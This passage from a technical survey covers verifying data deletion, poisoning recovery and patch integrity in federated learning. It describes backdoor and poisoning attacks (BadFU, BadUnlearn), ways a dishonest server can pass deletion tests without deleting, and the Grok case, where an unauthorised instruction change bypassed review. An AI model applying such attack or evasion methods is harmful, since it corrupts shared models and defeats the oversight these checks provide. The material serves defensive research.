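zkUnlearner's times look impressive but cover a single step. The time to produce a proof grows in proportion to the number of steps, so 10,000 steps would take about 2.6 hours for a network with only a few dozen weights. Its proofs are always 192 bytes and quick to check. In exchange, the proof system needs a trusted setup, in which somebody generates public parameters from secret numbers and then destroys the secrets. Anyone who kept them could forge proofs.

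ZK-APEX's proof is 401.5 megabytes, a substantial upload for a phone. Producing it needed only 0.7 gigabytes of memory, and Maheri and colleagues estimate that a recent iPhone could finish within a few hours. Extrapolating from small pieces of the computation, they estimate that proving full retraining of the same model would take 25 million hours. Even if that figure is too high by a factor of a thousand, proving exact deletion from a model of this size is far beyond these proof systems.

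Eisenhofer and colleagues also assume that one server holds all the data, as do Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues note that in federated learning, the data owners would have to prove that they did their own training correctly. A retrained hospital model would need a proof from every remaining hospital in every round, along with proof that the server had combined the results correctly. A hospital might have enough computing power for this, but a phone that takes part only while idle and charging probably would not.

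### Trusting a chip maker

Attested hardware avoids most of this computation. In *Proof of Unlearning*, Weng, Yao and colleagues (2022) ran both training and deletion inside Intel SGX, a trusted execution environment. They used the SISA method, which trains several separate models, and saved intermediate versions of each. The protected program keeps a compact record of which data the server may use. When a deletion request arrives, the program removes the deleted data's entry from that record, discards every saved model that the data influenced and retrains from the last unaffected one. It then signs a statement that links the permitted data, the training program and the hash of the new model, so the user only has to check a signature.

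A server could delete the data from one copy of a model and keep answering users with another, which a proof about the first copy cannot prevent. Weng and colleagues therefore use a second protected program to monitor whether later predictions come from the new model. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes the same problem for any model behind a remote service, and reports that nobody had yet built a system that verified every stage from the raw data to the final answer. Participants in federated learning can check the model more easily because they receive the weights and can compare the hash of those weights with the one in the proof.

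The experiment used a network with roughly 77,000 weights and 56,073 shopping records, one of five parts of the dataset. The extra bookkeeping took about 3 megabytes, and the model reached 95.14% accuracy before any deletion. The task is more realistic than those in the cryptographic experiments, but the model is still small. The widely used version of SGX gave programs only about 94 megabytes of protected memory, so Weng and colleagues had to store the data and saved models outside it and verify them each time the program loaded them.

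To get this speed, users have to trust Intel and assume that the protected programs contain no bugs. Weng and colleagues do not defend against side-channel attacks that steal the hardware's secret keys. Nguyen and colleagues add that attestation shows which code the hardware loaded, but does not guarantee that the code ran to the end without interference.

### A shared record of requests

Another option is a ledger that several parties maintain together. Nguyen and colleagues propose one that records signed deletion requests, the deletion algorithm and its settings, hashes of the model before and after, and any disputes. The models are kept elsewhere in encrypted storage. An auditor can later check who requested what, in which order, and whether a stored model is the one the operator registered at the time.

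This makes it hard for an operator to invent a request afterwards to explain a suspicious change. It also helps restore an earlier version, since the hash identifies the right file. But the ledger does not show that the new model results from the deletion. If an operator registered a sabotaged model, the ledger would still record its hash accurately.

Participants have to trust that enough of the parties maintaining the ledger are honest. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the service provider and one or two participants maintain it, using Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance to agree on entries. This method needs at least $3f + 1$ members to tolerate $f$ dishonest ones. A group of three therefore tolerates none, and protection from a dishonest provider would require at least three other members.

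### Testing the finished model

The easiest check is to test the model after the deletion. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey, divides such methods into those that observe the model's behaviour and those that examine its parameters. Gao and others developed behavioural tests for federated learning in *VeriFi* (2022), which gives departing participants a "right to verify" alongside the right to be forgotten. A participant marks some of its hardest and most distinctive records and uses them to test the model on its own device. These are the records on which a model that has never seen them is most likely to behave differently.

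Other tests use a backdoor as the mark. The participant adds a trigger to some of its records before training, asks for their deletion, and then checks whether the trigger still works. Suppose that the trigger produces the chosen label in 10% of cases by chance and nearly always if the backdoor remains. The participant tries ten images and gets the chosen label at least five times. The probability of this happening by chance is

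$$\sum_{k=5}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{10-k} \approx 0.0016 ,$$

or about one in 600, so the participant would have good reason to believe that the data's influence remained.

This test plants a real backdoor in the shared model, and the backdoor stays there if the deletion fails or the participant never requests one. A server that looks for poisoned updates would also have difficulty telling an honest tester from an attacker. Gao and others compared five verification methods across seven unlearning methods and favoured one that does not interfere with training or create new security risks.

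Limited coverage is another weakness. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) objects that existing tests require people to alter records before training and work only for a small set chosen in advance, and it proposes a test that needs no prior changes. Under the existing tests, a patient who withdraws years later is unlikely to have a scan that was altered in this way. *PrivEraserVerify* (2026) adds that VeriFi neither speeds up deletion nor guarantees privacy, and tries to combine both aims with verification.

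Testing requires little trust in others, because the participant runs the test itself. It is also the only one of these approaches that measures the model's behaviour. But it reveals only behaviour the participant thinks to test, so it provides almost no evidence of exclusivity. For example, a participant that checks whether its own data are gone will not find a backdoor that uses someone else's trigger.

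### Passing the test without deleting

A server operator who receives a deletion request knows which records the requester is likely to test. The operator can change the model's behaviour on those records without removing the rest of what the model learned from them. In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) sorted verification methods into two types and devised procedures that a dishonest provider could use to pass both while keeping the information it was supposed to remove.

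*Really Unlearned?* (2024) also found that a provider could get past existing tests with some further training, and proposed a defence called IndirectVerify. The participant prepares two related sets of data, "trigger samples" and "reaction samples". It asks for the trigger samples to be deleted, then tests the model on the reaction samples, whose classification depends on whether the trigger samples were in the training data. A server that adjusts only the model's behaviour on the trigger samples should fail the test. Experiments and a mathematical analysis based on influence functions support the method, but it again requires the participant to prepare altered data before training. It was also designed to resist one way of cheating, and a server that knew about the method might find another.

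Cryptographic proofs hold up better against this objection because they do not rely on the model's behaviour. They are still vulnerable to the forged batches described above if the server can choose its own randomness. Combining proofs with tests would help, since a proof can show that the server followed the procedure and a test can show whether an approximate procedure worked.

### Requests that depend on the model

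Even a perfect deletion can reveal the deleted record if people decide what to delete after seeing the model. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2023) gives a small example in which the "model" is the sum of the records. The database contains either −2, −1 and 2, or −2, 1 and 2. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative value asks for deletion. Otherwise, everyone with a positive value does. The sum after deletion is 2 in the first case and −2 in the second, so it reveals whether the database had contained −1 or 1.

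| Original records | First sum | Records deleted | Sum after deletion |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| −2, −1, 2 | −1 | −2, −1 | 2 |
| −2, 1, 2 | 1 | 1, 2 | −2 |

Someone who knows how people react can tell from the final sum alone whether the database once contained −1 or 1. The server has deleted that record exactly, and a proof of unlearning would be valid, but the other people's choices about whether to stay still reveal what the record was. In a more realistic case, an attack on a published model identifies one person, and other members of that person's group withdraw in response. The group's reduced presence in the next model then reveals that the person belonged to it.

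Chourasia and Shah propose adding enough noise to limit what each model reveals about the people still in the database, so that those people's later decisions can carry less information about anyone who has left. They also require the server to keep no hidden calculations influenced by deleted records, because these can leak information over successive releases. This requirement would rule out an archive of past updates like FedEraser's and conflicts with VeriFUL's goal of reversibility.

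Federated learning makes such requests more likely because participants receive a new model every round and can base deletion requests on it. Weng and colleagues exclude these requests from their guarantee. Eisenhofer and colleagues' proofs would still show that the server had followed the procedure, but their security definition covers only whether deleted records return to the training set, not what the model reveals about them.

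### A faithful deletion can still do harm

All these methods check how the operator handled a request, not whether the request was harmless. Wang and colleagues account for malicious data owners who submit altered data or request deletions to damage the model, but a commitment to the data cannot prove that deleting a genuine record is safe.

The BadFU attack, in which a participant activates a backdoor by deleting the records that masked it, would satisfy VeriFUL's goals. The server could remove the masking records completely, on time and by the agreed procedure, and leave every other contribution intact, including the poisoned records. The proof of deletion would be valid, but the model would have a working backdoor, and participants who checked the proof might trust that model more than one with no proof.

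Verification could also make the damage harder to repair. Eisenhofer and colleagues' scheme never removes a record from its deleted list, and a deleted record's bit in zkUnlearner stays at 0, so an operator that discovered the backdoor could not suppress it by restoring the masking records. It would have to identify the poisoned records and delete those too. In zkUnlearner, however, each owner signs the commitment to its own bits, so the attacker could refuse to sign.

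## How are emergency repairs and patches issued, and who checks them?

An operator who discovers that a shared model is faulty or poisoned can usually respond quickly by returning to an earlier version, removing a participant they believe is malicious, or sending out corrected weights, code or settings. All three responses bypass the averaging of participants' updates, and their urgency creates pressure to shorten the reviews that an ordinary change would get.

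### Rollback, removal and correction

Rollback is the fastest repair because the operator already has the file. *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (Gorkhali and Shrestha, 2026) proposes a release process for hospitals based on a literature review. Each hospital validates a new model on its own data, then a pilot group uses it before everyone receives it. If performance drops or a privacy control fails, the system returns to the last approved version. That version needs no new approval, so the rollback's safety depends on the quality of the original one.

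Poisoning makes it harder to choose which version to restore. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) point out in *FedRecover* that the round in which an attack began is unknown, so the server may be unable to identify a clean earlier model. *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) introduces Crab, a method that selects an earlier model and has the honest participants resume training from it. Rollback can also undo legitimate changes. If an operator deletes a patient's data in March and restores February's model in April, that data influences the model again.

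Removing a participant stops its future updates but doesn't undo its past influence, as *FedTrident* (2026) notes for a system that classifies road conditions. The operator must also repair the model. Removal often comes before any review. Under Gorkhali and Shrestha's proposal, a hospital that repeatedly sends abnormal updates is excluded from training until someone investigates, so an honest hospital with unusual patients could be excluded, at least temporarily. *FedUP* (2025) warns that attackers could deliberately trigger the clean-up over and over, so that training never converges or the model forgets useful knowledge.

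Issuing corrected weights, code or settings carries a different risk from restoring an earlier version, because the patch has never been in use and may reach every participant within hours of somebody writing it.

### Who can object to a patch?

Published descriptions of federated platforms mostly cover ordinary changes, so it is hard to tell how much of the review process operators skip in an emergency. The descriptions do show who could stop a bad patch.

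*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes Google's system for phones, in which the server accepts a new training task only if it meets four conditions. Engineers must have built it from auditable, peer-reviewed code, and its tests must pass in simulation. Its use of memory and other resources must stay within a safe range, and it must run on every version of the phone software that its engineers say it supports. Phones can receive the task as soon as the server accepts it. Only peer review is likely to catch a well-disguised malicious change, but it is also the one condition that takes up people's time in an emergency. Even a good patch may not reach every phone, because some run software that is many months out of date.

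NVIDIA FLARE, an open-source platform for federated learning, gives institutions more say over what runs on their machines. It has commands to stop a job, remove a participant or shut the system down. According to NVIDIA FLARE's *Identity Security*, the server used to enforce one policy on who could issue commands, but each organisation now sets a policy for its own machines. The server checks a job on submission, and every site checks it again before running it. Submitters need a separate permission to run code they wrote themselves. An urgent patch can therefore be delayed at a hospital that hasn't authorised its author.

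These local checks have gaps. Some job-management commands, such as deleting a job, run only on the server, so a hospital's policy doesn't affect them. Sites can add their own authorisation checks, but the software treats no answer from such a check as approval. NVIDIA FLARE's *Unsafe Component Detection* describes another automatic check, which lets a job load only the software components on a site's approved list. The software skips this check when a site permits the job to bring custom code. A hurried fix that arrives as custom code would therefore get less automatic screening than a routine job, and the site would have to rely on its own review.

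Flower (2026), which makes another widely used platform, is previewing a system in which reviewers sign a particular version of an application. Each site lists the reviewers it trusts and can block everything else. This saves 100 hospitals from each reviewing the same code, but a signature covers only one version, so every patch needs a new one. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, requires the data's owner to review and approve every job by hand. The *Federated Learning Interoperability Platform* (FLIP), for medical imaging, gives each site a veto over any project. A veto gives strong protection against a malicious patch, but a hospital that is slow to approve a fix can keep running faulty code.

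In *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), a practitioner explains that an updated model still needs monitoring after approval because it may meet a target in testing and miss it later.

### Rebuilding a model from its history

Cao and colleagues made the first systematic study of how to repair a poisoned federated model. Their method, FedRecover, restarts training on the server and estimates the model updates each honest participant would have sent, so the participants avoid most of the work of retraining.

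The server stores every model and every update during the original training. Let $\bar w_t$ be the original model in round $t$ and $\bar g_t^i$ the update that participant $i$ sent. During the repair, the model in the same round is $\hat w_t$, which differs because the attackers are gone. The server estimates the participant's new update as

$$\hat g_t^i = \bar g_t^i + \tilde H_t^i\,(\hat w_t - \bar w_t),$$

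where $\tilde H_t^i$ approximates how fast the participant's update changes as the model changes.

The earlier example, in which four participants hold the value 2 and a fifth holds 7, shows what the correction adds. In the second round, the four each moved the shared value by 0.25 from 1.5, but without the fifth they would have started at 1. Since each participant moves the value halfway towards its own, every unit by which the starting value falls adds half a unit to their move. The estimate is therefore

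$$0.25 + (-0.5)(1 - 1.5) = 0.5 .$$

They would have moved exactly this far. FedEraser, an earlier method, keeps the length of each old update, so it would have reused the length of 0.25.

The estimate is exact here because the rate of change is constant. In a neural network the rate varies, so errors accumulate. FedRecover therefore collects real updates from the participants in the first few rounds, at regular intervals, whenever an estimate is suspiciously large, and in the last few rounds. In one test on handwritten digits, 40 of 100 participants were malicious, and their backdoor worked on every triggered image. After the repair it worked on 1% of them, the same as after retraining, and the participants did 88% less work on average than retraining would have required.

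### An attack on the repair itself

The rounds in which FedRecover contacts participants give undetected attackers another chance to attack. Cao and colleagues recognised this, but found that the repair still worked when their detector missed some attackers, which they attributed to the small number of such rounds. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning*, tested BadUnlearn, an attack designed specifically for the repair, which aims to make the repaired model resemble the poisoned one. The attackers can behave normally during the original training, so the server has no reason to exclude them before the repair.

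The test again used handwritten digits and 100 participants, 20 of them malicious. The server detected and removed those 20, but a fifth of the remaining 80 then attacked the repair. The table gives the share of test images each model misclassified. In the retraining column, the attack affected only the original run. The last two columns are for versions of UnlearnGuard, the defence that Wang and colleagues propose.

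| Aggregation rule | Poisoned model | Retraining | FedRecover | UnlearnGuard-Dist | UnlearnGuard-Dir |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain average | 23% | 5% | 24% | 7% | 6% |
| Median | 41% | 7% | 39% | 14% | 9% |
| Trimmed mean | 20% | 6% | 23% | 14% | 6% |

Under attack, FedRecover left the model about as bad as it was before the repair. When the server used the trimmed mean, the attack caused only part of this failure, since the error was 15% even when nobody interfered with the repair. Attackers who didn't know the server's aggregation rule did almost as much damage as those who knew it.

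With more sophisticated aggregation rules, repairing the model made it worse. FLAME, for example, had largely resisted the original attack, leaving an error of 6%, but repairing the model with FedRecover raised it to 21%.

The results for backdoors are less informative because the median and trimmed mean had already kept the backdoor out during the original training, so BadUnlearn had nothing to preserve under those rules. After the repair, the backdoor still worked on 98% of triggered images under plain averaging, compared with 2% under the median and 3% under the trimmed mean.

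The server could avoid the attack by not contacting participants at all. But when Wang and colleagues rebuilt the model from stored updates alone, it did little better than random guessing, misclassifying 85% to 90% of the digits when guessing would misclassify 90%. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) proposes a compromise in which participants help only in an initial phase and the server estimates everything after that. Errors can still build up, and the method has no earlier values to work from if the server detects an attacker at the start of training.

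### UnlearnGuard and its guarantee

UnlearnGuard also estimates updates from stored history, but checks each estimate against the participant's past behaviour. In the simpler version, UnlearnGuard-Dist, the server takes the participant's stored updates $\tilde g$ from the current round and the $r$ rounds before it. It accepts an estimate $\hat g$ only if

$$\max_{a}\,\lVert \hat g - \tilde g_a \rVert \;\le\; \max_{b,c}\,\lVert \tilde g_b - \tilde g_c \rVert ,$$

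where $a$, $b$ and $c$ range over those rounds. In words, the estimate may not be further from any past update than the past updates are from each other. Suppose that the model is a single number and the stored updates are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2. The largest gap between them is 0.3. An estimate of 1.15 passes, since it is at most 0.25 from any of them, but an estimate of 1.4 fails. The server then asks the participant for the real update.

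The second version, UnlearnGuard-Dir, compares directions and also rescales each estimate to a typical past length. It did better in the tests, with errors between 6% and 9%. The printed condition is probably a misprint, because it sets a maximum similarity to past updates instead of a minimum, and so would accept an estimate pointing the opposite way.

Wang and colleagues describe the method as provably robust. Their theorem bounds the distance between the repaired model $w_t$ and the model $\ddot w_t$ that retraining would have produced by the same round:

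$$\lVert w_t - \ddot w_t \rVert \le q^t\,\lVert w_0 - \ddot w_0 \rVert + \frac{1 - q^t}{1 - q}\,\eta M, \qquad q = \sqrt{1 - \eta\mu} .$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. $M$ is the largest error in any estimate, and $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of the error function. Since $q$ is below 1, the first term shrinks as training continues. For small steps, the second term approaches roughly $2M/\mu$, so the guarantee weakens as $M$ grows.

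The theorem requires every participant's error function to be strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, which is not true of neural networks. It also assumes that the server detected every malicious participant during the original training. BadUnlearn depends on some of them escaping detection, so the theorem doesn't cover the attack that the method is supposed to stop. The bound is the same one that Cao and colleagues had already proved for FedRecover, which BadUnlearn defeated.

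The case for UnlearnGuard therefore depends on the experiments. These included attackers who knew about the filter, and the better version's errors stayed between 5% and 8%. But the experiments covered only handwritten digits, and storing the history took up to 200 gigabytes even for the small model they used.

No published experiment appears to test the third kind of emergency change, an attack through the channel that delivers urgent patches in collaborative training. The closest evidence comes from companies that control their whole system.

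### Two failures in single-owner systems

CrowdStrike, a US security company, updated its software for protecting Windows computers in two ways. New versions of the program went through extensive testing, and customers could stay a version or two behind. Small configuration files describing new threats went out to everyone at once, so that protection arrived quickly. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

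CrowdStrike explained the accident in a preliminary review that month and a root cause analysis in August. The new file relied on 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20. An automatic validator missed the problem because of its own error, and the company trusted it partly because earlier files of the same kind had worked. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but many that had already crashed needed repair by hand.

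The file did come from CrowdStrike, so checking who had sent it would not have helped. CrowdStrike promised to validate such files further, release them in stages, and give customers more control over when they receive them. These changes would extend some of its existing precautions for ordinary updates to urgent ones.

The second case was deliberate. On 14 May 2025, somebody changed the written instructions that the chatbot Grok follows when it replies to users on the social network X. Grok began to raise claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, said the next day that the unauthorised change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had bypassed the company's review process. xAI didn't name the person responsible, and outsiders have only the company's account.

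xAI said it would publish Grok's instructions, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a team to monitor answers around the clock. A review process that one employee can get around is a policy more than a safeguard. To be reliable, the rule has to be part of the software that accepts the change, so that it won't run anything without the required approvals.

Both cases involved small files of settings or instructions rather than model weights, and neither involved several parties training a model together. Such files are easier to change in a hurry than weights and may get less scrutiny.

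### Signing the whole package

A signature on the weights alone would therefore miss part of the risk. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that covers everything a model needs to run. The publisher computes a hash of each file, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which divides text into pieces for the model. It lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest:

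$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}\big(H(f_1), H(f_2), \ldots, H(f_n)\big) .$$

Here $f_1$ to $f_n$ are the files and $sk$ is the publisher's secret key. If anyone changes a single setting in a file, its hash no longer matches and the check fails. The signature is a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage their models.

A valid signature shows who published the package and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the model is current. The signature on January's model is still valid in June. An attacker who controls the connection could send a hospital a genuine old version with a known fault, or hide that a patch exists.

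### Separate keys, expiry dates and old versions

The Update Framework, a specification for secure software updates from 2009, addresses both old versions and stolen keys. It works with any type of file, so it could deliver model weights as well as programs. It divides authority among four roles, each with its own keys.

| Role | What its keys sign |
|---|---|
| Root | The list of trusted keys for every role, and how many signatures each role needs |
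| Targets | The hashes and sizes of the files that recipients may install |
| Snapshot | The current version numbers of those lists |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot |

All these records carry expiry dates. According to The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata*, the timestamp is valid only briefly, and an automatic process signs a new one at regular intervals. A hospital that stops receiving fresh timestamps soon knows that something is wrong, even if it can't tell what. The hospital's software also stores the version numbers of the records it has already received and rejects anything older.

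The keys differ in how much harm a thief could do with them. The timestamp key is in constant use, so it has to stay on a connected computer, but it can't authorise a new file. A thief could at most use it to hide a patch until the other records expire. The root keys are the most powerful and should stay offline. If a thief steals fewer root keys than the required number, the remaining holders can replace them. The specification warns that safe recovery is nearly impossible if the thief has enough, because the attacker may already have taken over the recipients' machines.

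NVIDIA FLARE is more centralised in this respect. One project administrator creates the root certificate used to issue credentials to every server, participant and user, so anyone who stole its private key could presumably create new identities.

Protection against old versions complicates legitimate rollbacks. If hospitals have installed version 41 and the operator wants to return to version 40, their software will reject the old record. The operator has to reissue the old weights as version 42, in a new record with new signatures. This takes longer than pointing everyone to an old file, but it requires someone to approve the rollback explicitly and prevents an attacker from forcing one by replaying old messages.

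### A patch that needs three of five signatures

Suppose five hospitals each hold one targets key, and a patch needs signatures from any three. The operator finds a fault in the shared model and prepares a corrected version. Each hospital that approves the patch signs the record containing the corrected file's hash. Every participant's software installs the file only if valid signatures come from at least three different keys.

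A thief who steals one hospital's key can supply only one of the three signatures a patch needs. Signing repeatedly doesn't help, because the software counts each key once. The thief can't alter a patch that others have signed, because the hash would no longer match. The thief also can't block a good patch by refusing to sign, because the other four hospitals can supply the three signatures.

The stolen key still helps the thief, who now has to deceive or compromise only two other hospitals instead of three. The thief can also use it to sign a harmful patch in a trusted hospital's name, and a colleague in a hurry may sign because somebody else already has. The holders of the root keys should replace the stolen key as soon as they learn of the theft.

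If each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of losing at least three is

$$\binom{5}{3}0.05^3\,0.95^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.05^4\,0.95 + 0.05^5 \approx 0.0012 ,$$

or about one in 860, compared with one in 20 for a single key. Real thefts are often not independent. If all five hospitals keep their keys on the same kind of device, or rely on the same contractor, one flaw could expose them all.

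Requiring three signatures slows the release of a patch. Suppose the five hospitals would take 10, 20, 45, 120 and 480 minutes to see the request, examine the patch and sign. The patch could go out after 10 minutes if one signature were enough, after 45 minutes with three, and after eight hours if all five had to sign. The difference between needing one signature and needing three could be greater at night. If each hospital has a 30% chance of responding within an hour, the chance that at least one does is 83%, but the chance that at least three do is only 16%.

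The hospitals can reduce this delay by keeping staff on call, although a rota would defeat the purpose if it led staff to sign automatically. Threshold approval also doesn't ensure a careful review. Three hospitals that sign without reading the patch give little more protection than one, and even three careful hospitals could miss a backdoor. The benefit also depends on who holds the keys. Bittensor, for example, has a three-person approval group, but such a group is less independent than its size suggests if its members answer to the same organisation.

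### Public logs, stages and delays

A public log makes it harder to issue a patch secretly. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, keeps a log where anyone can add a signature but nobody should be able to remove one. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced tools for using these "transparent signatures" with models. If participants accept only logged releases, an attacker who steals a key has to leave a public record of using it, but someone has to monitor the log to notice. The OMS format also permits private keys and private logs, so a valid OMS signature may not be publicly visible.

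Publishing settings, as xAI promised to do with Grok's instructions, is weaker evidence because readers can't tell from the published text whether the running system uses it.

A staged release limits the damage from a faulty patch that everyone approved in good faith. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty update to 1% of the affected computers first and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Staging works when faults show up quickly, as crashes do, but a backdoor could pass through every stage unnoticed.

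Operators can also impose a waiting period between approval and installation, which gives participants time to inspect the log entry and object. A one-day delay matters little for a routine release but could be dangerous when a model is already doing harm. But if the operator can skip the delay by declaring an emergency, so can an attacker who has taken over the operator's account.

One way to ease this is to require fewer approvals to stop a system than to change it. The five hospitals might let any one of them suspend a faulty model at once, but still require three signatures for a new version. A thief with one key could then interrupt the service but couldn't install anything. That may be a good trade only if clinicians can manage without the model for a few hours. The thief could also suspend the model repeatedly, which resembles FedUP's warning about attackers who keep triggering the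 clean-up.

### Official guidance on change control

*Privacy and Security Controls*, a practical guide to securing federated systems from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, recommends change control, logs that nobody can alter, and giving each person only the access their role requires, only when they need it, to guard against misuse by operators. Every participant should have its own certificate, and the coordinator should reject any certificate it has revoked.

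GovTech Singapore advises operators to build production software through an approved automated process rather than on someone's laptop, sign the result, and verify the signature before installing it. An engineer might be tempted to skip these steps in an emergency.

At a minimum, operators should record the model version, code version, configuration and participants for every run. They should also record when each round began and ended, whether secure aggregation was on, who dropped out and where the operator stored saved models. An investigator could use these records to find a version to return to and see which participants had contributed to it. Gorkhali and Shrestha would add each hospital's validation results and whether the version had been approved.

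GovTech Singapore leaves the details of change control to each deployment, including how many people must approve an urgent patch and which checks an operator may postpone. Participants who want rules on these points would have to agree on them before an emergency. For hospitals, the natural place to set them is the contract under which they join.

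## Can the coordinating server change the model alone, and would participants notice?

Rules for approving patches bind an operator only if participants' software rejects models that lack the approvals. In basic federated learning, participants load whatever the server sends at the start of each round. An operator can therefore change the model without announcing a patch by sending the altered model in the next ordinary round.

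A hospital that tests each new model would notice a sudden loss of accuracy, but probably not a small change or a backdoor, because no participant knows what the correct model looks like. Suppose three hospitals propose changing a weight by 1, 2 and 6, which average 3. If the server applies 4 instead, each hospital can compare it only with its own proposal, and 4 is a plausible average.

### What a dishonest server could do

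Besides dropping or altering updates, a dishonest server could give some of them extra weight, add its own change to the average, send out an old model, or send different models to different participants.

The operator may also have a motive. Banks or hospitals that train together often hire an outside company to run the server, and that company doesn't own the model. Qin, Yang and Tang (2026), in *Repurposing Backdoors for Good*, suggest that such a company might skip updates to save computing time, or sabotage them to favour one institution over its rivals. *PRoVeFL* points out that a compromised server could also work with malicious participants and favour their updates.

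### Different models for different participants

Secure aggregation is meant to show the server only the total of the participants' updates. In *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) found that a server can defeat this protection by sending different models to different participants in the same round. It can then recover one chosen participant's update from the total, however many others take part. This works even against a perfect secure aggregation protocol, because the server influences each update through the model it sends, while such protocols assume that it has no control over what participants submit.

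This finding concerns privacy, because the server learns about one participant's data without necessarily making the shared model worse. It is relevant to sabotage only because both problems begin when participants load a model they haven't checked.

Ma, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Flamingo*, describe a defence that adds no overhead to their secure aggregation system. The mask that participants $i$ and $j$ share in round $t$, which one adds and the other subtracts, comes from a secret seed $h_{i,j,t}$. The defence adds the hash of the model $M$ that each participant received:

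$$\text{mask} = \mathrm{PRG}\big(h_{i,j,t} \,\Vert\, H(M)\big).$$

Here PRG is a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short seed into a long series of random-looking numbers, and $\Vert$ joins the two values end to end. If both participants received the same model, they derive the same mask, and it cancels in the total. If they received different models, the first might add 40 while the second subtracts 73, which leaves −33 in the total. The same thing happens at every weight, so the server gets only noise.

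The defence protects participants but doesn't alert them to an attack. They might see only that a round had failed, which also happens when there is no attack. They would have to compare hashes with one another to find out that the server had sent them different models.

If every participant received the same altered model, all the hashes would match and all the masks would cancel, so neither would reveal the change. A saboteur would probably prefer this approach, since the aim is usually for every participant to use the altered model.

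### Checking a sum

To detect an altered model, participants need evidence that the server calculated the model correctly from their updates. Pasquini and colleagues note that checking the total of those updates is meaningless if the server alone then uses it to compute the new weights. Participants have to compute the new weights themselves, or at least repeat the server's calculation.

The simplest approach uses the homomorphic commitments described earlier for deletion. If the three hospitals commit to their changes of 1, 2 and 6, anyone can combine the commitments into a commitment to 9. A server that reported a total of 12 could not open the combined commitment to that value. For a whole model, every participant must make one commitment per weight.

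Some other schemes use homomorphic encryption for the same purpose, which lets a server add up encrypted updates without decrypting them. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) lists PriVeriFL, from 2024, as an example. Encryption keeps the updates private, but participants still need a separate check that the server added up all of them and nothing else. Most verifiable schemes are also limited to sums and weighted averages.

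Liao, Li and Wang (2026), in *EIFL*, reduce the check to one number per participant, however large the model is. Let $g_i$ be participant $i$'s model, written as a list of weights, and let $V$ be a list of random numbers of the same length. The inner product $V \cdot g_i$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Inner products add up in the same way as the models do:

$$V \cdot \sum_i g_i = \sum_i V \cdot g_i .$$

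Suppose three hospitals have the two-weight models (1, 2), (3, 0) and (2, 4), which add up to (6, 6). Their inner products with $V = (5, 3)$ are 11, 15 and 22. These add up to 48, which is also the inner product of $V$ with the correct total. If the server returned (7, 6), the inner product would be 53, and every hospital would know that something was wrong.

The server can defeat the check if it knows $V$ in advance. The false total (9, 1) also gives 48, and anyone who knows $V$ can easily find such a total. Many earlier schemes therefore had participants agree on a secret and hide it from the server, so a single leak could defeat the check. In EIFL, participants generate $V$ from the hash of the server's answer. The server must fix its answer before $V$ exists, and any change to the answer produces a different $V$. If the server gave participants different answers, they would generate different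 versions of $V$ and the check would fail.

EIFL also has participants, rather than the server, finish computing the model. The server adds up masked models and returns a masked total, which participants unmask on their own machines. The server never has access to the finished model, so it has no version of its own to release. But it also can't filter out poisoned updates, because it can't read them.

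The guarantee has other limits. Liao and colleagues assume that participants follow the protocol and that none of them helps the server, because earlier work found verification infeasible otherwise. The check also covers only the participants that the server lists as online, so a server could presumably leave out a hospital by reporting that it had dropped out, as long as enough others remained. Because the check compares only one number, its security depends on that number having a very large range, although the proof treats a forgery as harder to find when the model has more weights.

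In the largest timing test, with 100 participants and 100,000 weights, verification took each participant about 0.17 seconds out of 8.8 and added 7.8 kilobytes to roughly 940 kilobytes of other traffic. In separate tests on a model with 1.2 million weights, accuracy was 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points lower than under plain averaging, and training needed 7% to 11% more rounds. Liao and colleagues attribute this mainly to rounding the weights to 16 bits.

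### Proving that the server filtered honestly

A server that uses robust aggregation discards some updates, so its result can't be checked against the total of all updates. The server has to prove that it discarded the right ones. Lesaignoux and colleagues note that earlier schemes combined filtering with verification but did not verify the filtering decisions. Their protocol verifies these decisions, using a filter they chose because its decisions are relatively easy to prove correct.

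The filter compares the direction of each update with the direction of the group. Participants scale their updates to the same length, and the server adds the scaled updates to get a reference. The server calculates the cosine similarity between each update and the reference, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It drops updates whose similarity is below a published threshold and averages the rest at their original lengths.

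Suppose three hospitals send the scaled update (1, 0) and a fourth sends (0, 1). The reference is (3, 1). Similarity to the reference is about 0.95 for the first three and 0.32 for the fourth. With a threshold of 0.903, the value used in the paper's benchmarks, the server drops the fourth hospital's update.

Before the server calculates anything, each participant publishes a commitment to every weight in its scaled update and another to the update's original length on a bulletin board where nobody can change or delete an entry. The participant sends the actual values to the server privately. The server then proves that it calculated the similarities and applied the threshold correctly, and that it averaged exactly the updates that passed.

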